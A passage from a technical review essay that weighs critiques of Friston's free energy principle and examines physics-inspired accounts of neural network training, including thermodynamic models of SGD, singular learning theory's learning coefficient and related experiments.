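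Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. For a thrown ball, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up along the path, and the ball takes a path where small changes leave the action almost unchanged. They point out that nobody can learn to throw a ball from this principle, but one can use it to simulate a particular throw. In their view, researchers can likewise use the free energy principle to simulate an organism once they have chosen a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over causes and observations, and that choice is falsifiable.

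Millidge and colleagues accept that the free energy principle is an interpretation that no experiment can refute, but they reject its comparison to the principle of least action. In physics, least action comes with the empirical claim that much of the physical world follows laws that can be derived from an action. Not every possible system follows such laws, and if most physical systems didn't, least action would be correct mathematics that physicists had little use for.

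They suggest Noether's theorem as a closer parallel. Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a system described by an action corresponds to a conserved quantity. For instance, if the laws don't depend on the direction a system faces, its angular momentum stays constant. This too is a correspondence between two kinds of mathematical object. Friston and colleagues agree in a footnote that Noether's theorem may be the better analogy, and credit Millidge with the analogy.

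The parallel makes the free energy principle look more predictive than it is, though. Someone who knows that a molecule is floating in empty space, undisturbed by light or collisions, can predict that its angular momentum won't change, even if they know nothing about the forces between its atoms. But knowing only that an organism persists and has a boundary isn't enough to write down its free energy, which depends on the steady state. Millidge and colleagues argue more generally that one has to know the dynamics before one can identify the free energy, so the principle doesn't naturally predict how a system will behave.

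Millidge also invented a "Principle of Prime Action" as an example of an empty principle. It holds that every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. No observation could refute this. Multiplying the formula for the action by a constant does not change the laws of motion, so for almost any observed path one can choose a constant that makes the action exactly 7. Millidge suggests judging principles by the simplicity of the laws they require, and suspects that prime action would require ugly ones.

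The formula produced by the multiplication trick is nearly as simple as the ordinary one, which suggests that complexity isn't the problem. Prime action is useless because countless other paths also have an action of 7, so the formula doesn't pick one out, whereas least action does when combined with the formula and the starting conditions. The free energy principle falls somewhere between them. The steady state, Γ and Q together determine the average motion, but the steady state alone doesn't, since coffee can have the same even mixture whether someone stirs it clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all.

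The formula works better in reverse, as a way to design motion that leads a system to a chosen steady state. Millidge and colleagues suggest it could help with the computer methods statisticians use to draw random samples from complicated distributions, where a little circulation can speed up the sampling, just as stirring spreads the cream faster.

Ramstead and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that only the models derived from it can be falsified, and that a wrong result usually comes from a mistake in applying it. That seems right, but if a failed model doesn't count against the principle, a successful one can't count as evidence for it. Gershman likewise asks which assumption deserves the credit or blame when a model fits the data or fails to.

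### Living things and the theorem's conditions

Other critics complain instead that the theorem's conditions are too strict for the systems that interest biologists. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to an early version of the central result. Friston and co-authors responded with a formulation that Millidge and colleagues say further restricts how sensory and active states may influence each other.

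Some of the conditions clearly fail. Organisms age and die, so none is ever in a true steady state, and X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses. The assumption that the surroundings are also in a steady state is more troublesome. A person's body stays much the same inside when they go for a walk or fly to a conference, and Millidge and colleagues point out that the principle was supposed to explain this ability to stay stable while the surroundings change. If the mathematics assumes a stable environment, it may leave out the hard part of the problem.

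The Markov blanket causes subtler problems. Miguel Aguilera, Millidge and two colleagues showed in 2021 that, except under very restrictive conditions, neither a physical boundary nor a statistical one implies the other. The rock's surface is a physical boundary, since heat reaches the core only through it. But if the surface is at 15 degrees and the core at 20, the air is probably below 15, because heat from the core is keeping the surface warm. The core therefore carries information about the air that the surface doesn't, so the surface isn't a Markov blanket. The earlier example had to assume that it was.

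Memory is a more serious case. Millidge and colleagues credit Biehl with noticing that the blanket condition seems to prevent internal states from accumulating knowledge about the world. Suppose a squirrel has buried a nut and wandered off. Its brain holds information about where the nut is, though nothing it now sees or smells reveals the location. The blanket condition requires that internal states give no information about the outside beyond what the present state of the boundary gives. It therefore rules out this kind of memory, which makes it an odd foundation for a theory of inference.

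The assumption about σ can fail in an organism that regulates itself well. If a body keeps its core at 37 degrees in all weather, no function can recover the weather from the core temperature. Some other internal state would have to carry that information.

Friston's group has since loosened the conditions. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reformulated the principle in terms of whole paths through time, and Sakthivadivel's *Remarks on the mathematics of the free energy principle* (2025) continues this work. The principle no longer requires a steady state, and the inside and outside need only be independent given the boundary's whole history and the starting state. The squirrel is no longer a counterexample, because its senses registered the nut when it buried it. The reply to Byrnes is right that critics who rely on work from before 2022 may be treating the principle unfairly.

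But the new version strengthens Byrnes's objection. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues derive the independence of paths from one main requirement, that inside and outside don't influence each other directly. They treat this as what it means for a thing to exist. More things now meet the conditions, so knowing that a thing meets them tells us less about it.

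The two complaints are compatible because they concern different claims. "Any system that meets these conditions can be described as minimising free energy" is a theorem, provided the conditions are stated correctly, and no experiment could confirm or refute it. "Brains meet these conditions" is an empirical claim, and it is false if one takes the steady-state conditions literally. Friston and colleagues accept this distinction, saying that the principle isn't falsifiable as mathematics but may be insofar as it refers to a specific class of phenomena.

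Defending the free energy principle by saying that brains approximately meet its conditions requires knowing how much error the approximation introduces. Physicists can calculate this error when they treat planets as points, but Millidge and colleagues report that nobody knew how well the free energy results hold under small violations of their assumptions. Relaxing the assumptions also changes what some of the results mean. One version describes only the average motion over many imagined copies of a system, and Aguilera and colleagues found that the path of a single system can differ greatly from this average, even in simple linear cases.

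### Map and territory

If an organism's "beliefs" come from a definition, they may belong to the scientist describing it rather than to the organism. Thomas van Es argued in 2020 that the literature confuses scientists' models of organisms with models that organisms themselves have. Scientists can describe an organism as modelling its surroundings, but it doesn't follow that the organism does any modelling. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related complaint about Markov blankets, which began as a tool for simplifying calculations in statistical networks. They argued that Friston's followers had come to treat the blankets as real boundaries in the world. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, warns that metaphors turned into mathematical models can become "mindless metaphysics".

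Andrews agrees that people often mistake the mathematics for the world, but thinks that van Es also confuses generative models with scientific models. A generative model is a joint probability distribution, while a scientific model is something researchers build to learn about a target. An organism could have a generative model without doing anything like scientific modelling. For Andrews, the free energy principle is empty because it is a structure without an interpretation, but this should be well known and isn't a fault.

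Ramstead and colleagues, who revised their paper in June 2025, deny that there is any confusion. They argue that a scientist's model is a map of a part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. That is possible in principle, just as a historian can draw a map of a sailor who carries a map. But the historian needs some evidence that the sailor had one, and Ramstead and colleagues give little evidence of the equivalent for their systems. They repeatedly assume that systems model their environments, or model them optimally, which is what Byrnes and van Es wanted to see established.

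Ramstead and colleagues also argue from the principle of maximum entropy, the rule that one should choose the most spread-out probability distribution consistent with what one knows, to avoid building in unsupported assumptions. They show that minimising free energy is mathematically equivalent to maximising entropy under a suitable constraint, and conclude that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of a physical system, given our state of knowledge. That qualification matters a great deal, because in the dice example a wrong average would have given a wrong answer. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that the choice of model "does most of the heavy lifting".

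They also insist that they need only describe the organism as if it were performing inference, without assuming that it literally is. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston explains "as if" as a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. He argues that an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, even though someone planning to land there would need to know about the craters. Inference, he argues, can likewise be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons. But the astronomer can use the sphere to predict where the moon will be next week. Describing neurons as if they were inferring is justified in the same way only when the description comes with a definite model that predicts what they will do.

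Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff offer a better defence of realism. They accuse critics of a "literalist fallacy", which is to demand that an organism embody every detail of the mathematics before a free energy model can be called true. Realists about science rarely ask that much, since a model can omit some things, distort others and still be partly true. Their main example is a set of models of eye movements, whose success they regard as initial evidence that the models describe something real. The argument is sensible and the evidence is of the right kind, but it supports those models rather than the theorem, which applies to every eye whatever it does.

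### Which predictions come from added assumptions?

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) is much harsher. It calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific", accuses the principle's supporters of counting every outcome as evidence in its favour, and demands its immediate retirement. Much of this repeats the tautology objection more forcefully, and a theorem is hardly unscientific just because it is a theorem. But the paper also claims that the principle has never produced a prediction about brains or behaviour that was new, testable and not fitted to the facts afterwards, and this factual charge deserves an answer.

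Claims that could be tested come from process theories, which specify how a brain might carry out the inference. The best known is predictive coding, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions down and lower areas send back only the errors in those predictions. According to Gershman, Friston and colleagues had to assume that the brain models the world as a hierarchy, with causes at each level generating those below, to derive predictive coding. They also had to assume that the brain treats different causes as independent, represents each with a bell curve, approximates the free energy by a quadratic formula, and lowers the result by gradient descent. Without these assumptions, minimising free energy is just Bayesian inference, and the principle makes no separate predictions about perception.

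Some of the assumptions have testable consequences. If a brain treats related causes as independent, it will make systematic errors, and its conclusions may depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Gershman notes that researchers have found such errors in human behaviour. He also reports ample support for predictive coding, but *Against predictive processing* disputes this, alleging both that predictive coding has failed empirically and that it is empty. If it is empty, it can't have failed empirically. Either way, predictive coding doesn't answer the objection that the free energy principle offers nothing new, since engineers and neuroscientists had the idea long before the principle, and Friston connected the two afterwards.

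Active inference extends the account to action. An organism can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its senses by revising the predictions or by acting to change what it senses. To explain planning, the theory adds a quantity called expected free energy, which the organism is supposed to minimise over its future observations. The reply to Byrnes concedes that this step doesn't follow from the principle, which concerns beliefs about the present and doesn't explain where goals come from. The reply favours treating active inference as merely inspired by the principle.

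Active inference, as a theory in its own right, can make different predictions from its rivals. In Gershman's simplest version, expected free energy is the unpredictability of the observations minus the information they are expected to provide. Suppose that food is in one of two boxes with equal probability, and that an animal can consult one of two signals. The first is a red or green light that reveals the right box. It has one bit of unpredictability and provides one bit of information, so its expected free energy is 0. The second is the same light with a tone that is randomly high or low. The tone adds one bit of unpredictability but no information, so the expected free energy is 1. Active inference predicts that the animal will choose the light alone, because its expected free energy is lower. If the animal only wanted information, it would have no preference.

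This prediction can easily become untestable, because in many versions of the theory the modeller gives the animal "prior preferences", which treat the outcomes it wants as the ones it expects. If the animal chose the signal with the tone, the modeller could conclude that it likes tones. Gershman shows that with this freedom the theory becomes Bayesian decision theory in a different notation, provided that the preferences match the animal's utilities. To compare the theories fairly, the modeller would have to fix the preferences beforehand, using the animal's other behaviour.

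### The neurons that played Pong

The reply to Byrnes offers DishBrain as its main example of a result that is hard to understand without the free energy principle. In this experiment, reported in 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human or rodent neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity, and connected it to a simulation of the arcade game *Pong*. Stimulation indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball. They found apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions. Further experiments indicated that learning required feedback that depended on what the culture did.

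This prediction could have failed, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. If a culture kept missing the ball indefinitely, the misses and the random stimulation that followed them would be part of its steady state, and therefore unsurprising by the principle's own definition. The theorem would describe that culture as minimising free energy just as well as one that learned to play.

The prediction came from several further assumptions about living tissue: that unpredictable stimulation counts as surprising to neurons over seconds and minutes, that neurons change their connections to reduce this surprise, and that a small culture can do so by controlling a paddle. The experiment is some evidence for these assumptions, and the free energy literature clearly helped Kagan and colleagues think of it. The charge that the principle has never led to anything new therefore seems overstated, though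 the credit belongs to the process theory.

The neurons may also have produced this result without predicting anything. Random stimulation might disrupt their connections until the culture happened upon a pattern of activity that stopped the stimulation. That pattern would then last because nothing was disturbing it. To separate the two accounts, experimenters could follow hits and misses with stimulation of equal amount and strength, predictable after hits and random after misses, and then swap the two in other cultures. If predictability matters, the cultures with swapped feedback should learn to miss.

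## When does a free energy formula for training predict something new?

Researchers have also written free energies for the training of artificial networks. As with DishBrain, the predictions depend on what the researchers add to the formula. Free energy suits training better than it suits attention, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) jostles the weights for thousands or millions of steps, somewhat as heat jostles molecules. This motion may settle into a steady, measurable pattern.

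### A temperature chosen to fit

If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stays fixed, the loss often stops falling before it reaches its minimum. The higher the learning rate, the higher the level at which it stops. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, explain this by proposing that SGD minimises

F = U − TS

Here U is the average training loss once training has settled, and S is the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely they fluctuate. T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

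Earlier researchers set the temperature T in advance, as proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples per step. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measure the loss U and the entropy S at many learning rates, then choose T for each learning rate so that the free energy is lowest at that rate's measured values. On a smooth curve, this makes T equal to dU/dS, the slope of loss against entropy. Physicists define temperature by the same formula, but they can also measure it independently with a thermometer. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum condition holds "by construction". They also compare each settled state only with the states that other learning rates produced, not with every possible distribution of weights.

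The formula can still be tested, because it requires loss to be a convex function of entropy, meaning that each extra unit of entropy adds at least as much loss as the one before. Suppose that three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2 and losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. The middle state has the lowest free energy at temperature T if 1.2 − T is no more than 1.0 and no more than 1.8 − 2T, which holds for any T between 0.2 and 0.6. If the last loss were 1.3 instead, T would have to be at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, which is impossible. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also predict that T rises with the learning rate, but if the curve is convex, this follows as long as entropy rises with the learning rate.

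They tested the idea by training a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, and each run lasted 1.6 million steps with 128 images per step. The network's normalisation layers make its output depend only on the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length still affects how far each step turns it, so they rescaled it to length one after every step. A narrow version of the network, with 8 channels, could not memorise all the training images ("underparameterised"), while a version with 64 channels could ("overparameterised").

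Entropy was the hard part to measure, because an accurate estimate requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues took 1,000 points from a run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and calculated an entropy from the total length of the links. They assume that this figure correlates with the true entropy. But a correlation isn't quite enough to test convexity. Suppose that, in the example that failed, an estimator gives entropies of 0, 1 and 1.2 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The states are still in the right order, but any temperature between 0.2 and 0.5 now fits.

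In the narrow network, loss, entropy and the fitted temperature all rose with the learning rate from 0.00018 to 0.01, after smoothing. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out lower rates, where training had not settled, and higher rates, where entropy stopped rising or the network did little better than guessing. They found the same pattern with a different network and with a harder set of images.

The pattern is consistent, but a system can produce it without minimising free energy over all distributions of its weights. Suppose there are only two weights, the loss is their squared distance from a minimum, and they are spread evenly over a disc centred there. Discs of radius 1, 2 and 4 have average losses of 0.5, 2 and 8, and each doubling of the radius adds 1.39 to the entropy. The middle disc therefore has the lowest free energy of the three at any temperature between 1.08 and 4.33. But an evenly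 filled disc never has the lowest free energy of all distributions, because the minimiser is the Gibbs distribution, which is a bell curve for this loss. So the convex curve may show only that bigger steps spread the weights more widely around a minimum.

The comparison between the two networks is more informative. At moderate learning rates, the wide network behaved like the narrow one. At low rates, its loss and entropy kept falling instead of settling, and the ratio of their changes, used here as the temperature, fell towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the noise that comes from using only some of the images at each step. If a network fits every image perfectly, the gradient for each image is zero, so the choice of images makes no difference. If it can't fit them all, the gradients cancel only on average, and each small batch still moves the weights.

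They illustrate this on a globe, where each "training example" is a great circle and the loss grows with distance from it. With two great circles, which always cross, SGD converged exactly to a crossing. With three, which generally have no point in common, SGD kept moving around the best compromise among them.

Real networks matched this account less closely. Near a perfect fit, the typical gradient for a single image should shrink in proportion to the average gradient, giving an exponent of 1. With all 50,000 training images the measured exponent was about 0.78, and it moved towards 1 as the training set got smaller. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the wide network was not overparameterised enough, which seems reasonable given that trend. The account is useful for explaining when training converges, but it concerns gradient noise, and one can state and test it without mentioning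 free energy.

### Training as an ideal gas

A later paper from much the same group derives its temperature from the noise instead. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) let the length of the weight vector change and add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They show that the length then settles at a value obeying the ideal gas law, pV = RT.

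The derivation takes only a few lines. Let r be the length of the weight vector, d the number of weights, η the learning rate and p the weight decay coefficient. Changing the length doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, and by Pythagoras's theorem a step at right angles makes the vector longer. Assume that the noise is isotropic, with the same variance in each of the d − 1 directions at right angles to the vector. If that variance is σ² at length 1, it is σ²/r² at length r. On average, then, each step changes r² in two ways:

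noise adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r²
weight decay removes 2ηpr²

The average gradient also lengthens the vector a little, which the derivation neglects. The length settles when the two changes are equal, and dividing both by 4η gives

p × r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 × ησ²/(2r²)

This is the gas law if weight decay is the pressure, r²/2 is the volume, ησ²/(2r²) is the temperature and R is (d − 1)/2.

The name "temperature" has some justification. Under isotropic noise, the direction of the weights settles into a Gibbs distribution with the loss as its energy and this T as its temperature. A researcher can also measure σ² from the gradients without first minimizing a free energy. The names "pressure" and "volume" are less justified. The paper's appendix defines them so that U − TS + pV, the form of free energy physicists use at fixed pressure, has its minimum at the length where the weights settle. According to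 the appendix itself, r^(d−1), which is proportional to the area of the sphere, would be a more direct geometric notion of volume.

By itself, the gas law restates the balance between noise and decay. It implies that the length r is proportional to the fourth root of η/p, so multiplying the weight decay p by 16 should halve r. Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat this prediction mainly as a sanity check, since it follows from the equations of motion without any thermodynamics. They looked for other tests that "do not follow directly" from those equations.

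One such test asks whether each settled state has the lowest free energy among the states reached with other settings. Another borrows the idea of an adiabatic process, in which a gas exchanges no heat with its surroundings. If such a process is reversible, the entropy stays constant, so the analogy predicts which combinations of learning rate and weight decay should give equal entropy. The last uses a Maxwell relation, one of the equations that physicists use to find changes in entropy from quantities that are easier to measure. For SGD with a fixed learning rate it becomes

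∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln p = (d − 1)/2

All three predictions held in a simulation with three weights and artificial isotropic noise. One prediction of the analogy was that changing the weight decay at a fixed learning rate would leave the entropy unchanged, and it did. But in this simulation the equations of motion already determine the whole distribution of the weights, so we can calculate the entropy directly from them. The thermodynamic analogy is another way to derive the same result.

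In real networks the noise isn't isotropic, so the energy in the Gibbs distribution is some function other than the training loss. This also limits the claim in the group's earlier paper, because SGD can't in general minimise U − TS among all distributions, with U as the training loss, if it settles into a distribution with a different energy. Nobody has a formula for that energy in an ordinary network, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues could test only the length prediction and the Maxwell relation.

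They trained a small version of ResNet-18, a common image network, with 43,692 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The lengths were close to the predicted ones, except when both settings were large. To test the Maxwell relation, they fitted a quadratic curve to the noisy entropy estimates and compared the two sides of the equation. The two sides differed by at most about 3%.

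That agreement is less independent of the length prediction than it appears. The total entropy is the entropy of the direction plus (d − 1) ln r. Because r is proportional to the fourth root of η/p, the (d − 1) ln r term contributes (d − 1)/4 to the derivative with respect to ln η and −(d − 1)/4 to the derivative with respect to ln p. The difference is (d − 1)/2, the entire predicted value. The agreement therefore adds only a test of whether the entropy of the direction responds equally to η and p, as it would if it depended only on their product.

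This could have turned out false, so the 3% result is real evidence. However, according to the paper's survey of earlier work, other researchers had already used the equations of motion to show that the settled distribution depends on that product. The thermodynamic analogy suggested a new way to check a known consequence. The check also relies on the assumption that the entropy estimator's error is about the same at every setting. Sadrtdinov and colleagues cite the success of the Maxwell relation as support for that assumption, but the same result can't confirm both the relation and the estimator.

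The ideal gas model also assumes that σ² is constant, but in the experiments it varied, mainly with the product of learning rate and weight decay. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest treating networks as a real gas, which adds a correction factor Z to the law, giving pV = ZRT. Every network obeys that law for some value of Z. We would learn something new from this extension only if someone could predict Z, as physicists can for many gases from the forces between molecules.

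### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, begins with Bayes' rule. An ideal Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of a network's weights a probability and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data, counting its prior. This is the "surprise" from the theory of inference again. Watanabe proved that after a large number of examples, n,

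F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest loss per example in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. Regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior probability.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the weights with a loss below ε fill an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide, although both losses have the same minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes λ as a kind of flatness for this reason.

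In a classical statistical model, where each weight has its own effect on the output, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are "singular" models, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU, a common type of unit, and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. This makes λ smaller than half the number of weights. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable error, is about λ/n. In this theory, a simpler model is therefore one with a smaller λ, not necessarily one with fewer weights.

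The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that changes with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the learner favours the simpler solution. With 100,000, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it favours the more accurate one. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. If the losses are equal, the learner always favours the solution with the lower λ once there is enough data, which is why *Patterning* (2026) says that λ determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

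Under the theorem's technical conditions, all this is certain for Bayesian learners, but SGD isn't one. It follows a single path through the weights and usually goes over the same examples many times, so n can stay fixed while the network changes a lot. *Math for AI safety* says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to SGD. The idea that SGD makes a similar trade-off is a separate hypothesis that experiments could contradict.

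*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows earlier work in treating the neighbourhood of any point on the training path as a "local Bayesian model". This definition lets researchers assign a λ to every stage of training, but it doesn't imply that training moves towards regions of low free energy.

They estimate λ with a method from *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which applied it to networks with up to 100 million weights. The method runs a noisy version of gradient descent from the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and records how much the loss rises on average. Multiplying this rise by n/ln n gives the estimate. The loss rises less when more of the surrounding weight space has low loss. The estimates depend on the sampling exploring the area around a minimum properly, and *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that researchers had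 paid comparatively little attention to whether such methods do.

### Do trained networks follow the formula?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict when grokking happens. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets unseen ones right. Watanabe's formula contains no training time, so Lakkapragada borrowed a law from chemistry, the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a reaction to energy. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the delay between memorising the training examples and getting unseen ones right grows exponentially with the drop in free energy.

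Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among these, a larger drop went with a longer wait, as the hypothesis requires, but only weakly. In a second test, on 60 tiny networks that go through several sudden changes in training, the slope had the wrong sign, though it had the right sign with a cruder method of detecting the changes. Lakkapragada calls this second test inconclusive.

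Even a strong relation would have been hard to interpret. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier that molecules have to cross, not on how far their energy drops on the other side. The experiment measured the drop, and Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

The paper's estimates of λ itself were more successful. For a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in a row, with 100 inputs and a bottleneck of r units between the matrices, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was close to 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but coefficients that are 13% and 14% too low. This is good evidence that the estimator is roughly accurate in a case with a known answer, but it doesn't settle whether SGD prefers a low λ.

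Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that hypothesis in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, and proved a version of Watanabe's formula that replaces loss with regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible. They used it to predict that training would move in steps from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret, and that λ would rise at each step.

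Their agent was a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment the cheese was in the top-left corner 40% of the time and in a random place otherwise. The mouse typically learned in three stages. At first it went up or left at random, then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it took a shortest route to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs the average estimates of λ in these stages were 28, 126 and 329. Regret fell sharply at each transition as λ rose. During the last stage λ drifted down while behaviour hardly changed. This also fits the formula, because a lower λ at equal regret means a lower free energy.

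These results could have contradicted the theory. For example, if λ had risen while regret stayed the same, training would have moved towards higher free energy. But a rise in λ as the mouse's behaviour becomes more elaborate is weak evidence for a Bayesian trade-off in particular, because a more elaborate policy needs more precisely set weights whatever process produces it.

The effect of delayed rewards is similarly ambiguous. When Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for delay, so that a shorter route brought a smaller advantage, the mouse took longer to reach the second stage or skipped it. The free energy formula implies a later switch when the gain is smaller, because the learner needs more data to justify the extra complexity. Ordinary gradient descent would also be slower, because a smaller gain produces a smaller gradient.

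The formula could also predict numerically when the switch happens, which should be when n/ln n equals the rise in λ divided by the fall in regret. Between the first two stages λ rose by about 98, so if regret fell by 0.01, the switch should come after about 114,000 episodes, counting each episode as one example. A match across several settings would be hard to explain by smaller gradients alone. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative and say that the precise relation between their posterior and SGD is an open problem.

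That relation matters for Elliott and colleagues' conclusion about AI safety. They suggest that a learner can favor a simple but unintended policy over a better, more complex one until there is enough data. For Bayesian learners, this follows from the theorem. If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner when its designer wanted it to seek the cheese. This shows that SGD can also get stuck on such a policy for a while, but not that it does so for the same reason.

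### Why SGD might prefer a low λ

The ideal gas model suggests a link between SGD and Bayesian inference. Under isotropic noise, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), while a Bayesian posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL). Apart from the prior, the two have the same form, with 1/T in place of n, so lowering the learning rate, which lowers T, would act like adding data. But when the noise isn't isotropic, SGD settles according to a different energy, whose λ may differ from that of the loss.

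In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies where noisy gradient descent goes after it reaches zero loss. For example, with two weights x and y, the loss x⁴y² is zero along both axes, but λ is 1/4 at typical points where x is zero and 1/2 at typical points where y is zero. If the learning rate is very small and the weights start where y is zero, Larsson's analysis suggests that they wander along that axis until they reach the axis where x is zero, and then stay there. The noise would therefore carry them to the lower λ without a Bayesian learner.

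Larsson acknowledges the limits of this result. The paper derives what the limiting motion should be but doesn't prove that the weights converge to it, and it covers only isotropic noise. The loss must also be analytic, a strong smoothness condition that networks with ReLU units generally don't meet. The result applies to very small learning rates on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's applies as the amount of data grows.

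Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, get closer to ordinary SGD by modelling it as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, if a steady state exists and the settings are reasonable, SGD's local steady state is effectively a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which weights SGD can reach. The first condition matters because, at low learning rates, the wide network in the CIFAR-10 experiment kept converging instead of settling into a steady spread of weights.

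These results help with a question from the discussion of a post called *My Impression of Singular Learning Theory*, where a critic asks what the theory adds to the familiar point that gradient descent finds weights with a low loss. Someone replied with an example in which the best weights form two crossing lines. The theory predicts that training will favour the crossing, while the familiar point doesn't distinguish between places on the lines. The person who replied isn't sure that the example is realistic, but it suggests an experiment. For a loss such as x²y², noisy descent ends at the crossing, according to Larsson's analysis, while gradient descent without noise would stop where it first reached a line. If ordinary SGD also stopped there, the theory's extra prediction would fail.

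### Finite data and the choice of weights

Another objection is that the formula may be inaccurate at realistic amounts of data, even for Bayesian learners. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula is correct with enough data, but argues that in a network with very many weights the errors with finite data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of weights. The theorem also treats a direction as flat only if it is exactly flat. With enough data, a direction in which the loss rises by a minute amount counts as fully curved, though no realistic data set would reveal the difference.

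One of Lakkapragada's experiments, on polynomials, illustrates this. Theory gives a λ of about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. A likely explanation is that some coefficients hardly affect the output. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ by one changes the output by less than 10⁻³⁰. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval, but that can't be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical. The experiment also used degrees up to about 1,000 with only 500 data points, too few to determine that many coefficients. The estimator responds to nearly flat directions, which may make it more useful in practice, but its estimate is then not the λ in the theorem.

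Critics also dispute what a low λ would explain. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* led to a debate about whether the theory accounts for how well neural networks do on new data. A defender argued that, assuming some relation between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, the theory largely explains why models with so many weights can generalise at all. The critic's side replied that this was never very mysterious from a Bayesian point of view, and that the harder problem is why networks prefer functions that suit real data.

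A small example supports the critics on this point. Consider two ways to describe a straight line with weights a and b:

f(x) = a + b³x
f(x) = a³ + bx

Both descriptions can produce every line. In the first, λ is 2/3 for horizontal lines and 1 for all others, because the loss is unusually flat around b = 0. In the second, λ is 2/3 for lines through the origin and 1 for all others. A Bayesian learner will lean towards horizontal lines with the first description and towards lines through the origin with the second. Which description does better on a small amount of data depends on the true line, so we can't use λ to tell which is better until someone specifies that line.

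Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied to the criticism by saying that singular learning theory addresses a different question from the one most deep learning researchers are asking, and that it would have been fairer to say so at the start. That seems right. The designer of a Bayesian learner can use the theory to find out which functions a given network favours. Explaining why networks do well on photographs or text also requires explaining why the patterns in such data are among the functions with a low λ.

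## Which ideas from physics have made predictions about neural networks that held?

Predictions from physics have held up better on questions that depend less on the patterns in real data, such as how many memories a network can store or how many layers it can have before training fails. In several such cases, researchers calculated a number and then found the same number, or one close to it, in networks.

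### Hopfield's memory network

The oldest case is the original version of the memory model that later turned out to resemble attention. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether many simple neurons could together act as a memory without anyone designing the circuit, much as many atoms can together act as a magnet.

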